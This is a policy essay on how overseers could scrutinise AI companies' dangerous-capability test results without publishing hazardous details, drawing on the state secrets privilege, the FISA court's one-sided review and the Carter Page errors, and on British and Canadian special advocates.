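# Independent scrutiny of hazardous AI capability results without publication

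## What is kept back from a dangerous-capability test, and who outside needs to see it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and some also give access to outsiders such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. Companies cite the results to justify releasing a model, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

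If a company published all the questions, model answers and methods from a test, anyone with the expertise could check its claims, but for some tests this would also publish instructions for an attack. If it published nothing, the public would have only its word. Courts and legislatures developed arrangements between these extremes long before AI, mostly for military and intelligence secrets. These include lawyers with security clearances, closed hearings, and summaries for people who may not read the original. In each, an overseer, meaning an outside person or body whose task is to check the organisation, reads some of what the public cannot. How well these arrangements would work for AI depends on what a test result contains, and much of a typical result is harmless.

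### The layers of a result

"The result" of an evaluation usually means its verdict, such as "this model gives novices no meaningful help towards a biological weapon". The layers beneath the verdict are, in order, a score and the threshold that gives the score its meaning, the method (including how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability), the test tasks, and the model's answers.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and illustrates it with invented examples. In one, the testers commit in advance to a threshold of 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, which is the score of a novice with undergraduate science training. Because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill. A model that scores 60%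 or more might have it, so the testers must look further.

Thresholds are often much vaguer than this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. A safety framework is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risk, and ideally it states which safeguards the company must have in place before a model reaches a given level of ability. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. If a company never clearly defined its threshold, an overseer who obtains the exact score may still be unable to tell whether the model crossed it.

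How a test was run matters most when the score is low. Testers try to draw out a model's abilities, which they call elicitation, by rewording prompts, supplying software tools, training the model further, or switching off the safeguards that make it refuse. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson and colleagues (2023) that single elicitation techniques can raise a model's benchmark score to that of a significantly larger model. So a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access makes false negatives more likely, meaning that tests miss dangerous capabilities the model has. Outside evaluators can often only send the model questions and read its replies, with little knowledge of how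 the company built it, and they get days rather than weeks. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Which layers are hazardous

Most of this literature uses a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his sub-types fit the layers of a test result fairly well. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent possibility, even one already in print.

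The model's answers are the clearest example of a data hazard, at least when the model answers well. McCaslin and colleagues list the details they regard as hazardous: how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to accomplish critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Test tasks can contain the same material, though testers can often remove it and leave the task intelligible. One invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a request for a protocol to enhance some trait of a pathogen. The published version omits the trait and the pathogen but keeps the four things the answer must cover and the type of laboratory the model should assume. Readers learn little more about the answer than its outline and length. They also learn that the question is about average in difficulty for the test, which a critic of the test would want to know.

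A verdict or a bare score seldom carries more than an attention hazard, but it can still help an attacker. For example, a statement that a named model is unusually good at producing harmful information and has poor safeguards shows them which model to use. Suppression also carries a risk because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

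Experts disagree most about whether to publish details of elicitation, the enhancements that testers apply to a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorted eighteen kinds of information from biological tests into three tiers in its March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Eleven are public, including the research question, the general method, the high-level findings and the study's limitations. Four go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers: full threat models (accounts of who might attack and how), in-depth methods, detailed analysis and elicitation. The remaining three stay private: specific vulnerabilities of a model, training data and private datasets. Many of the experts involved wanted elicitation details made public, but there was no consensus. The Forum's compromise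 is to publish the number of hours testers spent and the general kind of technique, but not the detailed methods.

Eight of the eighteen entries carry an asterisk because the right tier may depend on what the test finds. If a model fails, its answers would not help anyone cause harm. Some experts the Forum consulted go further and argue that a claim that a model lacks an ability calls for more openness than other claims, because it depends on the evaluator having tested for that ability properly. If the model succeeds, the same tasks and answers become hazardous, and the public may get only an overall risk level. The question then becomes whether the company's safeguards work, and details of how they fail are among the most dangerous information in the file. Overseers therefore need access to more sensitive material when a result is worrying than when it is reassuring.

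### Three reasons for withholding

Danger to the public is only one reason for withholding evidence from a report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some safety information could be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Commercial redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a nonprofit evaluator's study of how far AI speeds up the company's own research, Anthropic left the top-level conclusions alone but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. A third reason is state classification, in which a government legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it.

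Bostrom's typology distinguishes the first two grounds as enemy hazards, where information strengthens someone who threatens us, and competitiveness hazards, where it strengthens a rival. The difference affects who may safely read the evidence.

If a company shows its training methods to a committee of twenty legislators, none of whom builds AI models, the disclosure does harm only if the information reaches a competitor. The harm is then a financial loss to one firm, which a court could in principle make good. If the committee instead reads a working protocol for enhancing a pathogen and the protocol leaks, anyone with the skill can use it and no court could undo the leak. The chance of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each of *n* readers leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 18% for twenty readers with a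 1% chance each (an invented figure). A legislature might well accept those odds for a training method and refuse them for the protocol, especially as its members could do very little with the protocol even if they read it.

Showing training secrets to a professional evaluator can be riskier than showing them to a legislator. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But if the evaluator has biosecurity training and a secure room, showing them the protocol is much safer than showing it to a legislator.

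Some information is both a trade secret and a public danger. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, are a company's most valuable property, and a thief who copied them would also obtain whatever dangerous abilities the model has. But many redactions have one dominant reason, and overseers need to know which. A company that describes a trade secret as a public danger may deter a committee from making a request it has every right to make. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) only partly addresses this. It lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the full text for five years. The duty to justify redactions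 is useful, though the developer writes the justification itself.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classification differs from the other two grounds because it is a legal status that binds whether or not a given reader would do any harm. In the United States, the general rules come from *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order that President Barack Obama signed that December, and they involve three separate decisions.

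The President, the Vice President, agency heads and their delegates may classify information only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. The information must also fall within a listed category, such as cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, or the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A company cannot classify its own test results, and results it produces alone and keeps to itself fall outside the classification order. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear-weapons data. A government contractor who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.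 Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless items if together they reveal something more, a rule that could plausibly apply to a large set of test answers.

For a person to be cleared, an agency head, or someone acting for one, must find them eligible, and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement. To read a particular document, they must also have a need to know. This means that someone in the executive branch has found that they require the information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function", so a cleared scientist with no such function may not read the file.

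The executive therefore makes all three decisions, which is a problem for anyone whose job is to check the executive. The order has some protections against abuse. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so commercial grounds for withholding are excluded, at least on paper. People who already hold classified information may challenge its status and appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can request a declassification review, but without having seen the information. Officials must also mark which portions of a document are classified and, where the secret part is small, put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, which is a legal version of sorting a result into layers. These rules now apply directly to AI testing, because in June 2026 President Donald Trump used the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial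 Intelligence Innovation and Security* to order agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models.

### Four jobs of an overseer

An overseer may confirm facts, challenge reasoning, decide or advise on what should happen, or report to the public on what the company or the government has done. These jobs require access to different parts of a test result.

| Job | Score and threshold | Method and elicitation | Test tasks | Model's answers |
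|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | A sample, or all |
| Challenge reasoning | Yes | Yes, in detail | Examples, with cuts | Rarely |
| Decide or advise | Yes | Outline, with any dispute | No | No |
| Account to the public | Where safe | Effort and general approach | An example, with cuts | No |

All four need the verdict. Confirming facts means checking that the testers ran the test they described, on the model the company released, and got the score they reported. This is the job that requires access to the hazardous details, and a few technically competent people can do it. McCaslin and colleagues build on that with a proposal that would let a company leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent party, such as an AI security institute, and that party supplies a statement about them. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators are expertise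 in testing advanced models and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company.

Challenging the reasoning takes a different kind of reader, a critic who asks whether 60% was the right threshold, whether the imagined attacker was realistic, whether eight weeks of elicitation would have found what one week missed, and whether anyone on the testing team disagreed with the conclusion. To answer these questions, the critic rarely needs the pathogen's name but does need the threat model and a detailed account of the elicitation, which the Forum would share only within trusted networks. If the company's chosen reviewers are the only critics in those networks, the facts may be well checked while the reasoning goes untested.

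A minister or regulator deciding whether to act usually does not need to see the tasks and answers, but needs to hear both the verdict and the strongest objection to it. The public needs to know who checked the result, what they saw, and what they could not reveal and why.

The four jobs can be split among different bodies, which limits how many people read the hazardous layers. But those who decide, and those who answer to voters, must then rely on checkers whose evidence they have not seen. They can better judge how far to trust the checkers if the checkers publish a redaction statement, a note on what kind of material is missing from the public report and whether the conclusions depend on it.

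## What goes wrong when a judge hears only one side?

Judges have more power than most overseers to demand evidence, and in an ordinary case they also have help, because each side has a motive to find flaws in the other's filings. At an ex parte hearing, the judge hears only one side and has to find the flaws alone, in papers written by the side that holds the secrets. American courts have long done this in two settings. Under the state secrets privilege, a judge may accept the government's claim that a document is secret without reading it. The judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court do read what the government sends them, but the person the government wants to watch is absent and usually never finds out.

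### A report that no judge read

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers died. The civilians' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Air Force refused, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court, whose decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) is the foundation of the modern state secrets privilege.

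The trial judge had ordered the Air Force to give the documents to the court so that the judge could check them for privileged material. The Air Force refused that too, so the judge treated the government's negligence as established and awarded damages, worth about $500,000 to each widow in modern money according to the ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book*.

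The Supreme Court reversed the award. Under its rule, only the government can claim the privilege, and the head of the department must do so formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. If there is, the judge should not insist on an examination of the evidence, "even by the judge alone, in chambers". The more the other side needs the document, the further the judge should probe the claim, but no need overrides the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The Court warned against leaving control of evidence to the "caprice of executive officers". Yet the Air Force's sworn statements, the secret purpose of the flight and the general importance of air power were enough to satisfy it. It added that the widows should have accepted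 the Air Force's offer to let them question the surviving crew.

The justices also remarked that nothing suggested the electronic equipment had caused the accident. They meant that the widows could prove their case without the report, but this is also a good argument for reading it. If the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, a judge could probably have struck out any mention of it and released the rest, much as a tester can remove a pathogen's name from a test question. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of his book, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argued that the Court should have either read the report privately or let the widows' award stand.

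About half a century after the crash, a relative of one of the victims obtained the declassified report. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it showed that the secret project was unrelated to the crash, which resulted from errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew. The families told the Supreme Court that the Air Force's sworn statements had been false, but the Court declined to reopen the case. A federal appeals court rejected a second attempt in 2005. It reasoned that the Air Force might have meant that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked, which would make the statements true. Whether the Air Force lied is therefore still debatable, but no judge had compared its claim with the report when doing so could have changed the outcome.

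Later courts have read *Reynolds* as allowing a judge to look at the secret material but not requiring it. In 2010 a federal appeals court studied the government's classified statements, then voted six to five to dismiss a suit by five men who said a Boeing subsidiary had helped the CIA fly them to secret interrogation. The consequences of a successful claim of privilege have also grown. In 1953 the privilege removed some documents from the case, and the widows could continue without them. In 2011, in a dispute over a cancelled Navy stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that if a trial would expose state secrets, courts may not try the claims and neither side gets relief.

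The trial judge in *Reynolds* ruled that the government could keep its report secret, but that doing so would count against it in the case. The Supreme Court accepted a similar consequence in criminal cases, where the government may have to drop a prosecution if it will not disclose evidence the accused needs. It refused to apply the same principle to civil suits in which the government is the defendant. A regulator of AI companies could adopt the trial judge's rule and treat a test result that a company refuses to show anyone as a bad result.

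### How an application reaches the surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on government requests for wiretaps and searches aimed at suspected spies and terrorists. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes the steps for an application by the FBI:

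1. An FBI case agent fills in a request form with the facts that seem to establish probable cause. Supervisors and lawyers in the field office and at headquarters approve it.
2. A lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence drafts the application from the form and anything else the agent supplies.
3. The department sends the court an advance copy, and the court may respond with questions or comments.
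4. The agent compiles a "Woods File", which should hold a document to support every factual statement in the application. The agent and a supervisor sign a form saying that they have checked each one.
5. The Director or Deputy Director of the FBI certifies that normal methods could not reasonably obtain the information, and the Attorney General or a deputy approves the application.
6. The judge decides. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

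The FBI introduced Woods Files in 2001, after the surveillance court complained of errors in 75 counterterrorism applications. The files matter so much because nobody represents the target when the court considers an application. A judge who approves a wiretap in an ordinary criminal case also hears only the government, but the defendant may be able to challenge the wiretap later. Surveillance court orders generally face no such challenge.

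The court changed or refused about two in five of the applications that the government proposed in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that the government filed 254 final applications for wiretaps or searches that year, and that none of those seeking wiretaps failed. Those figures leave out what happens to the advance copies, which the government must send at least seven days before it wants a ruling. Counted from that stage, there were 257 proposed applications, of which the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused part of 15 and refused three outright. But a judge can only question what is in the application or notice that something seems to be missing.

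### Four judges and seventeen errors

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, whom it suspected of acting as a Russian agent. It renewed the order three times, and a different judge approved each application. Senior officials gave the first application more attention than usual before it went to the court. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) later found seven significant errors or omissions in it. The renewals repeated all seven and added ten more.

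The first application relied entirely on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer, for its claim that Page was coordinating with Russia over the election. It described Steele's earlier reporting as "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The FBI agent who handled Steele would not have approved that wording, because most of the reporting lacked corroboration and no criminal proceeding had used it. The application also left out recorded statements Page had made to an informant that conflicted with Steele's account. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted key parts of the reports. The next two renewal applications reported only that the FBI had found this person "truthful and cooperative", which made the interview sound like corroboration.

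Perhaps the most instructive error concerned Page's relationship with another US agency. He had been its approved contact from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about some of the same meetings with Russian intelligence officers that the FBI now treated as suspicious. The Justice Department lawyer drafting the first application asked the FBI about this relationship. The case agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the other agency had already told the FBI otherwise. When a supervisor asked again before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from the other agency. The supervisor relied on the altered email and signed. The FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

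Twelve of the 17 items on the inspector general's list begin with the word "omitted". The judges could not have found these omissions by reading the application more carefully, because the missing facts were in FBI files. The inspector general's team found them by reviewing more than a million documents and conducting over 170 interviews. The team found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the wiretap, or that the case agents had intended misconduct. It also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. The inspector general did not speculate about what the judges would have done with the full facts, but the Justice Department later told the court that the last two applications had not established probable cause.

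### Twenty-nine more applications

An inspector general looked closely at Page's case because it was so politically contentious. To find out whether it was typical, the same office visited eight FBI field offices and examined 29 of the 3,399 applications concerning Americans from fiscal years 2015 to 2019. The auditors compared each application with its Woods File, statement by statement. They found problems in all 25 of the files they could read, averaging about 20 per application, with about 65 in the worst. The FBI could not find the other four files, and in three of those cases it did not know whether a file had ever existed.

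The surveillance court then ordered the government to investigate the same 29 applications. The Justice Department reported 209 errors in 27 of them. It classed four as material, meaning relevant to the finding of probable cause, and said that none of the 209 invalidated a judge's decision. Most were small, such as wrong dates, misquotations and typing mistakes. In one of the material errors, the application said that the target had expressed support for an organisation but omitted evidence that the target had said it to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. In another 209 instances, the Woods File lacked adequate support, which the FBI later found elsewhere. When the FBI checked its files for more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 were missing or incomplete.

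The rate of material errors, four in 29 applications, is lower than the Page case might suggest. But the Justice Department decided which errors in its own work were material, and the inspector general declined to make that judgement. The auditors picked the sample by judgement rather than at random, so it cannot give a reliable rate for all 3,399. More seriously, they did not look for relevant facts that the applications had left out, because a Woods File shows only whether the statements in an application have support. The audit would therefore have missed a repeat of most of the Page errors. The Justice Department began reviewing samples of applications for completeness in May 2020.

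A company's safety report could fail in the same way. Every score in it might match the company's records while the report left out a test that went badly, and a reviewer who checked only the stated scores would find nothing wrong.

### Outside advisers

A 2015 law gave the court a partial substitute for an opponent. The court must appoint a security-cleared outside adviser, called an amicus curiae or "friend of the court", when it thinks an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case. The adviser assists the judge, whereas a special advocate protects the interests of the excluded person.

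The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people in 2024, a year with 352 applications. Some of those appointments may have been in the same case. Judges therefore decide nearly all applications without an adviser, roughly as one would expect when the test for appointing one is based on novel law. The first Page application depended on disputed facts, so it might well not have met that test. Even an adviser on the case would have needed the FBI's files to find most of the errors.

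In April 2024 Congress extended the rule to the court's reviews under Section 702, a law that let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate order for each target. The court instead reviewed the programme's procedures, usually once a year. It now had to appoint an adviser for each review unless it found this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. If it appointed one, it had to rule within 60 days of the government's submission. The court noted this deadline in its March 2025 opinion, which followed a review in which it had outside help (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2025).

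The 2024 rule may soon have nothing to apply to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, and collection continues only because the court approved another year in March. The older duty to appoint advisers on new questions of law remains. By 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to restore the programme through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Senator Wyden's office, 2026), a bill that would change surveillance law more broadly, has sections on accuracy procedures and the appointment of advisers.

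The court's March 2026 opinion is secret. The American Prospect (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that it requires agencies to "re-engineer" their search-filtering tools to comply with the rules on Americans' information. Officials must review opinions with significant legal interpretations for secrets and make them public within 180 days. In September Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the deadline had passed almost two weeks earlier. In late October the government was still withholding the opinion, and Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused it of breaking the law to hide misconduct. The judges seem to have found a fault, but the public could not learn what it was while Congress was deciding whether to renew the programme.

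### Speed, leaks and candour

Defenders of one-sided review say that it is quick and limits the number of people who could leak, and that lawyers who appear alone have a special duty to be honest. They also point out that a wiretap is useless if the target knows about it.

That last argument is sound, but it covers only cases where giving notice would defeat the purpose. The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2014, when it held that police seeking a court order for material from the broadcaster BSkyB could not rely on evidence BSkyB had not seen, because the law entitled BSkyB to a hearing. An AI test result usually involves no suspect to tip off, so the case for excluding critics has to rest on the danger of the information itself.

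The need for speed is a good reason to hear only one side before a first decision in an emergency, but a weaker one at renewal. The three Page renewals came months after the first order, which left time for someone to look for contrary evidence. The 60-day limit in Section 702 cases shows that Congress thought an adviser could work to a deadline.

Adding a reader does increase the risk of a leak, but only slightly when a surveillance application already passes through agents, supervisors, several layers of lawyers and a judge. If each reader again has a made-up 1% chance of leaking it, adding a sixteenth reader to fifteen raises the overall risk from about 14.0% to 14.9%. In *Reynolds* the extra reader would have been a judge. Judges on the surveillance court have since come to read classified files routinely, so the refusal to let a judge see an accident report looks excessive.

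The strongest safeguard on paper is the duty of candour. Lawyers need not make the opponent's case in an ordinary hearing, but in an ex parte hearing they must tell the judge all the material facts, including unhelpful ones. The surveillance court's rules likewise require applications to contain all material facts. James Boasberg, a judge who served on the surveillance court, has defended the court against the charge of being a rubber stamp. In remarks reported by Law360, Boasberg said of a routine approval, "they submit all the material, and I'm just signing off".

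In the Page case the government had not given the court all the material, and for the most part the lawyers who dealt with the court did not know this. They had a duty to disclose it but depended on the investigators for their facts. When the Justice Department lawyer asked the right question, the case agent who was building the case against Page answered it. The inspector general's audit identifies confirmation bias as a risk of relying on case agents to check their own statements. An agent convinced of a target's guilt may honestly think that a contrary fact is unimportant.

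Since July 2021, case agents have sworn to the facts before the court, a job previously done by a headquarters official who typically lacked close knowledge of the case. The Justice Department also planned to stop warning field offices which applications it would check. These changes make agents answerable for what they swear and give them less time to tidy a file before an inspection. All 29 audited applications predate the changes, so the audit cannot show whether they work.

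## Can a cleared lawyer stand in for someone who is shut out?

Some courts let a security-cleared lawyer read secret evidence and argue against it for the person who may not see it, unlike the surveillance court's outside advisers, who do not represent the target. In the United States, the cleared lawyer is usually the person's own. Britain and Canada instead appoint a separate lawyer, called a special advocate, and restrict what the advocate and the person may say to each other.

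### The person's own lawyer

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs secret evidence in US federal criminal trials. The judge issues a protective order setting out who may read the material and where. The defence lawyers obtain security clearances and read the documents in a secure room. They may not share them with anyone who lacks a clearance, which usually includes their client. Before the defence sees anything, prosecutors can ask the judge, without the defence present, to let them delete passages or replace a document with a summary. The defence must later give notice of any classified information it intends to use in court. If the prosecution objects, the judge may accept a summary instead, but only if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If no summary is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the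 judge can dismiss the charges.

A cleared lawyer may be allowed to see evidence that the client cannot while preparing the case. In 2008 a US federal appeals court upheld an order that let cleared lawyers read classified documents but not share them with their client, Wadih el-Hage, who was convicted over the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa. At trial, however, the jury is not allowed to see evidence that has been withheld from the defendant. In the same year another appeals court held that jurors should not have received full versions of documents that Ahmed Omar Abu Ali, on trial for joining al-Qaeda, had seen only in redacted form. It upheld the conviction because it considered the error harmless.

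The rules are looser for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, who are challenging their detention rather than standing trial. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that they could challenge it in federal court, a Washington judge issued a common protective order for their cases. Their lawyers needed clearances and worked on classified papers at a secure site near Washington. They could not tell a client anything classified unless the client had told them first. The judge could rely on evidence that the detainee never saw, as long as the lawyer had a fair chance to contest it. In 2012 the government tried to make lawyers whose clients' cases had ended sign an agreement giving the Guantánamo commander final authority over their visits, but a judge refused to allow it.

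The advantage of this model is that the lawyer can keep talking to the client. For example, if the lawyer has read that an informant saw the client at a camp in a particular year, the lawyer cannot mention the informant but can ask where the client was that year.

British judges have considered a similar arrangement, a "confidentiality ring" of lawyers who promise not to tell their clients what they read, and have rejected it for national security material. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, gave the reasons in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), a review that Parliament had required. Clients cannot instruct their lawyers about evidence that the clients have not seen. Lawyers may give something away by accident, even by falling silent, or come under pressure to reveal it. Vetting could also embarrass lawyers who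 fail it. The fear of pressure has some basis. The American lawyer Lynne Stewart went to prison for helping to pass a jailed client's messages to his followers, though that case involved no classified documents. But the objection about instructions applies at least as strongly to a special advocate, who can barely speak to the excluded person.

### How Britain came to use special advocates

Until the late 1990s, foreigners whom the Home Secretary wanted to deport on security grounds could go only to an advisory panel. They had no right to a lawyer at its hearing and, according to The Justice Gap, were given little or no detail of the allegations. Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist facing deportation to India, challenged this system at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against Britain in 1996. The court accepted that some intelligence had to stay secret but thought a state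 could protect it and still give the person a substantial measure of justice. It pointed to Canada, where, as the court understood it, a cleared lawyer questioned witnesses in the person's absence.

Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that can hear secret evidence with a special advocate present. The method then spread to other areas, including control orders, which imposed curfews and similar limits on terrorism suspects. According to QEB, a barristers' chambers, senior judges acknowledged that special advocates could help test evidence but doubted that they could make up for a person not knowing the case against them.

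In *Al Rawi* (2011), former Guantánamo detainees were suing the government for complicity in their mistreatment, and the government wanted to defend itself with secret evidence. The UK Supreme Court held that judges had no power to allow this in an ordinary claim for damages and that only Parliament could give them that power, which it did in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Ministers described the choice as one between justice through a closed procedure and "no justice at all".

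### A closed material procedure, step by step

The 2013 Act covers civil cases in the higher courts. A typical case proceeds as follows:

1. A minister, another party or the judge proposes a declaration that the case may involve secret evidence. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that the declaration would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice".
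2. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate, who can talk freely with the excluded person and that person's own lawyers. The government first runs a "taint check", to see whether the advocate learned anything in earlier cases that might slip out in these conversations.
3. The government gives the advocate the secret material. From then on, in Ouseley's phrase, "the shutters come down". The advocate needs the court's permission to send the excluded side a message, and the government sees a draft first and may object. The excluded person can still write to the advocate, who may do little more than acknowledge receipt.
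4. The advocate lists passages that the government could safely disclose. The two sides negotiate over redactions and gists, and the judge rules on the rest. Subject to the right to a fair trial, the judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security.
5. The judge reviews whether the declaration still serves justice.
6. At trial, the court sits partly in public and partly in closed session. In closed session the advocate can cross-examine witnesses, make arguments and call evidence.
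7. The judge writes an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one. The intelligence agencies check the open one for secrets before its release.

If the Attorney General appoints two advocates, one can read the secret material while the other leaves it unread and keeps talking to the excluded person. The two advocates may not discuss the material during that time.

Between June 2013 and June 2018, courts received 54 applications for declarations, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted nearly all of them and revoked none. Most of the English damages claims concerned British actions abroad, but the Act is not limited to such cases. The UK Human Rights Blog (2026) describes a declaration from October 2025 in a challenge to the police's decision to question a man and keep the contents of his phone. In the period Ouseley reviewed, no damages claim reached a full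 trial, and nearly all settled. The evidence on special advocates at trial therefore comes from judicial reviews, in which courts examine whether an official decision was lawful.

### Leaving the evidence out

Before 2013 the government's main protection in such cases was public interest immunity. Tomkins, in *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom*, lists it as one of three ways Britain handles secret evidence in civil cases, along with closed procedures and the secret hearings of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. A minister certifies that disclosure would harm the public interest, and the judge weighs that harm against the needs of justice. If the judge upholds the certificate, neither side can use the material. In *Reynolds*, the American state secrets privilege had the same effect on the accident report.

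The rule applies equally to both sides, but it can distort the result. A government may have to pay a claimant it could have beaten by using intelligence, and a claimant may lose a good case because the proof is in government files. Ouseley's clearest example of the second problem is a challenge by campaigners to British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which they won in the Court of Appeal. They had to overcome a legal presumption that officials had acted properly, and the closed material allowed them to do so. Martin Chamberlain, the campaigners' barrister and now a High Court judge, thought the claim would probably have failed under public interest immunity.

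The objection to a closed procedure is that it lets one side rely on evidence that the other side cannot answer. Some respondents to the review believed that courts now hear in secret what they would once have heard in public. Ouseley rejected this because, as far as anyone knew, judges had never ordered the disclosure of national security material over a minister's certificate. The settlements are harder to assess because they are confidential and nobody can know how those cases would have ended under the old rules.

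The 2013 Act also lets a judge penalise the government for secrecy, much as the trial judge in *Reynolds* tried to do. If a judge refuses permission to withhold a document, the government may still keep it back, but the judge can then bar it from relying on certain points or require it to make concessions. The government says it has never withheld a document after such a refusal. The penalty does not apply when the judge agrees that the document is dangerous. The Act covers only national security, so an AI company's trade secrets would not qualify unless disclosing them would damage national security.

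### Canada's version

Canada adopted special advocates by a similar route. Its ministers could sign a "security certificate" to detain and deport a non-citizen, and a judge reviewed the certificate on evidence that the person and their lawyers might never see. In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this was unfair, because a judge alone could not fully make up for the person's inability to challenge the evidence. It gave Parliament a year to fix the law, and Parliament added special advocates in 2008.

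In *Harkat* (2014), the same court upheld the new scheme in the case of an Algerian man accused of links to al-Qaeda. As in Britain, the advocate needs permission to communicate with anyone about the case after reading the secret evidence. But the court told judges to grant it liberally and to refuse only where the government showed a real, rather than speculative, risk that harmful information would get out.

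| | US: own lawyer | UK: special advocate | Canada: special advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the lawyer | The client, or the court for those who cannot pay | The Attorney General, though the person may ask for someone | The judge, who normally follows the person's request |
| Whom the lawyer answers to | The client | Not the excluded person | Not the excluded person |
| Contact after reading the secrets | Yes, but not about the secrets | With the government's agreement or the court's permission | With the judge's permission, which should be easier to get |
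| Can the court rely on evidence the person has not seen? | Not to convict at a criminal trial, but yes in Guantánamo cases | Yes | Yes |

### What special advocates say is wrong

Some of the best-informed critics of closed procedures are the special advocates who work in them. When ministers proposed extending the procedures to all civil cases, 57 of the 69 special advocates objected that this departed from a basic principle of justice. In 2021, 33 advocates sent Ouseley a joint account of the problems they had encountered. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) reports that together they had experience of every case under the Act.

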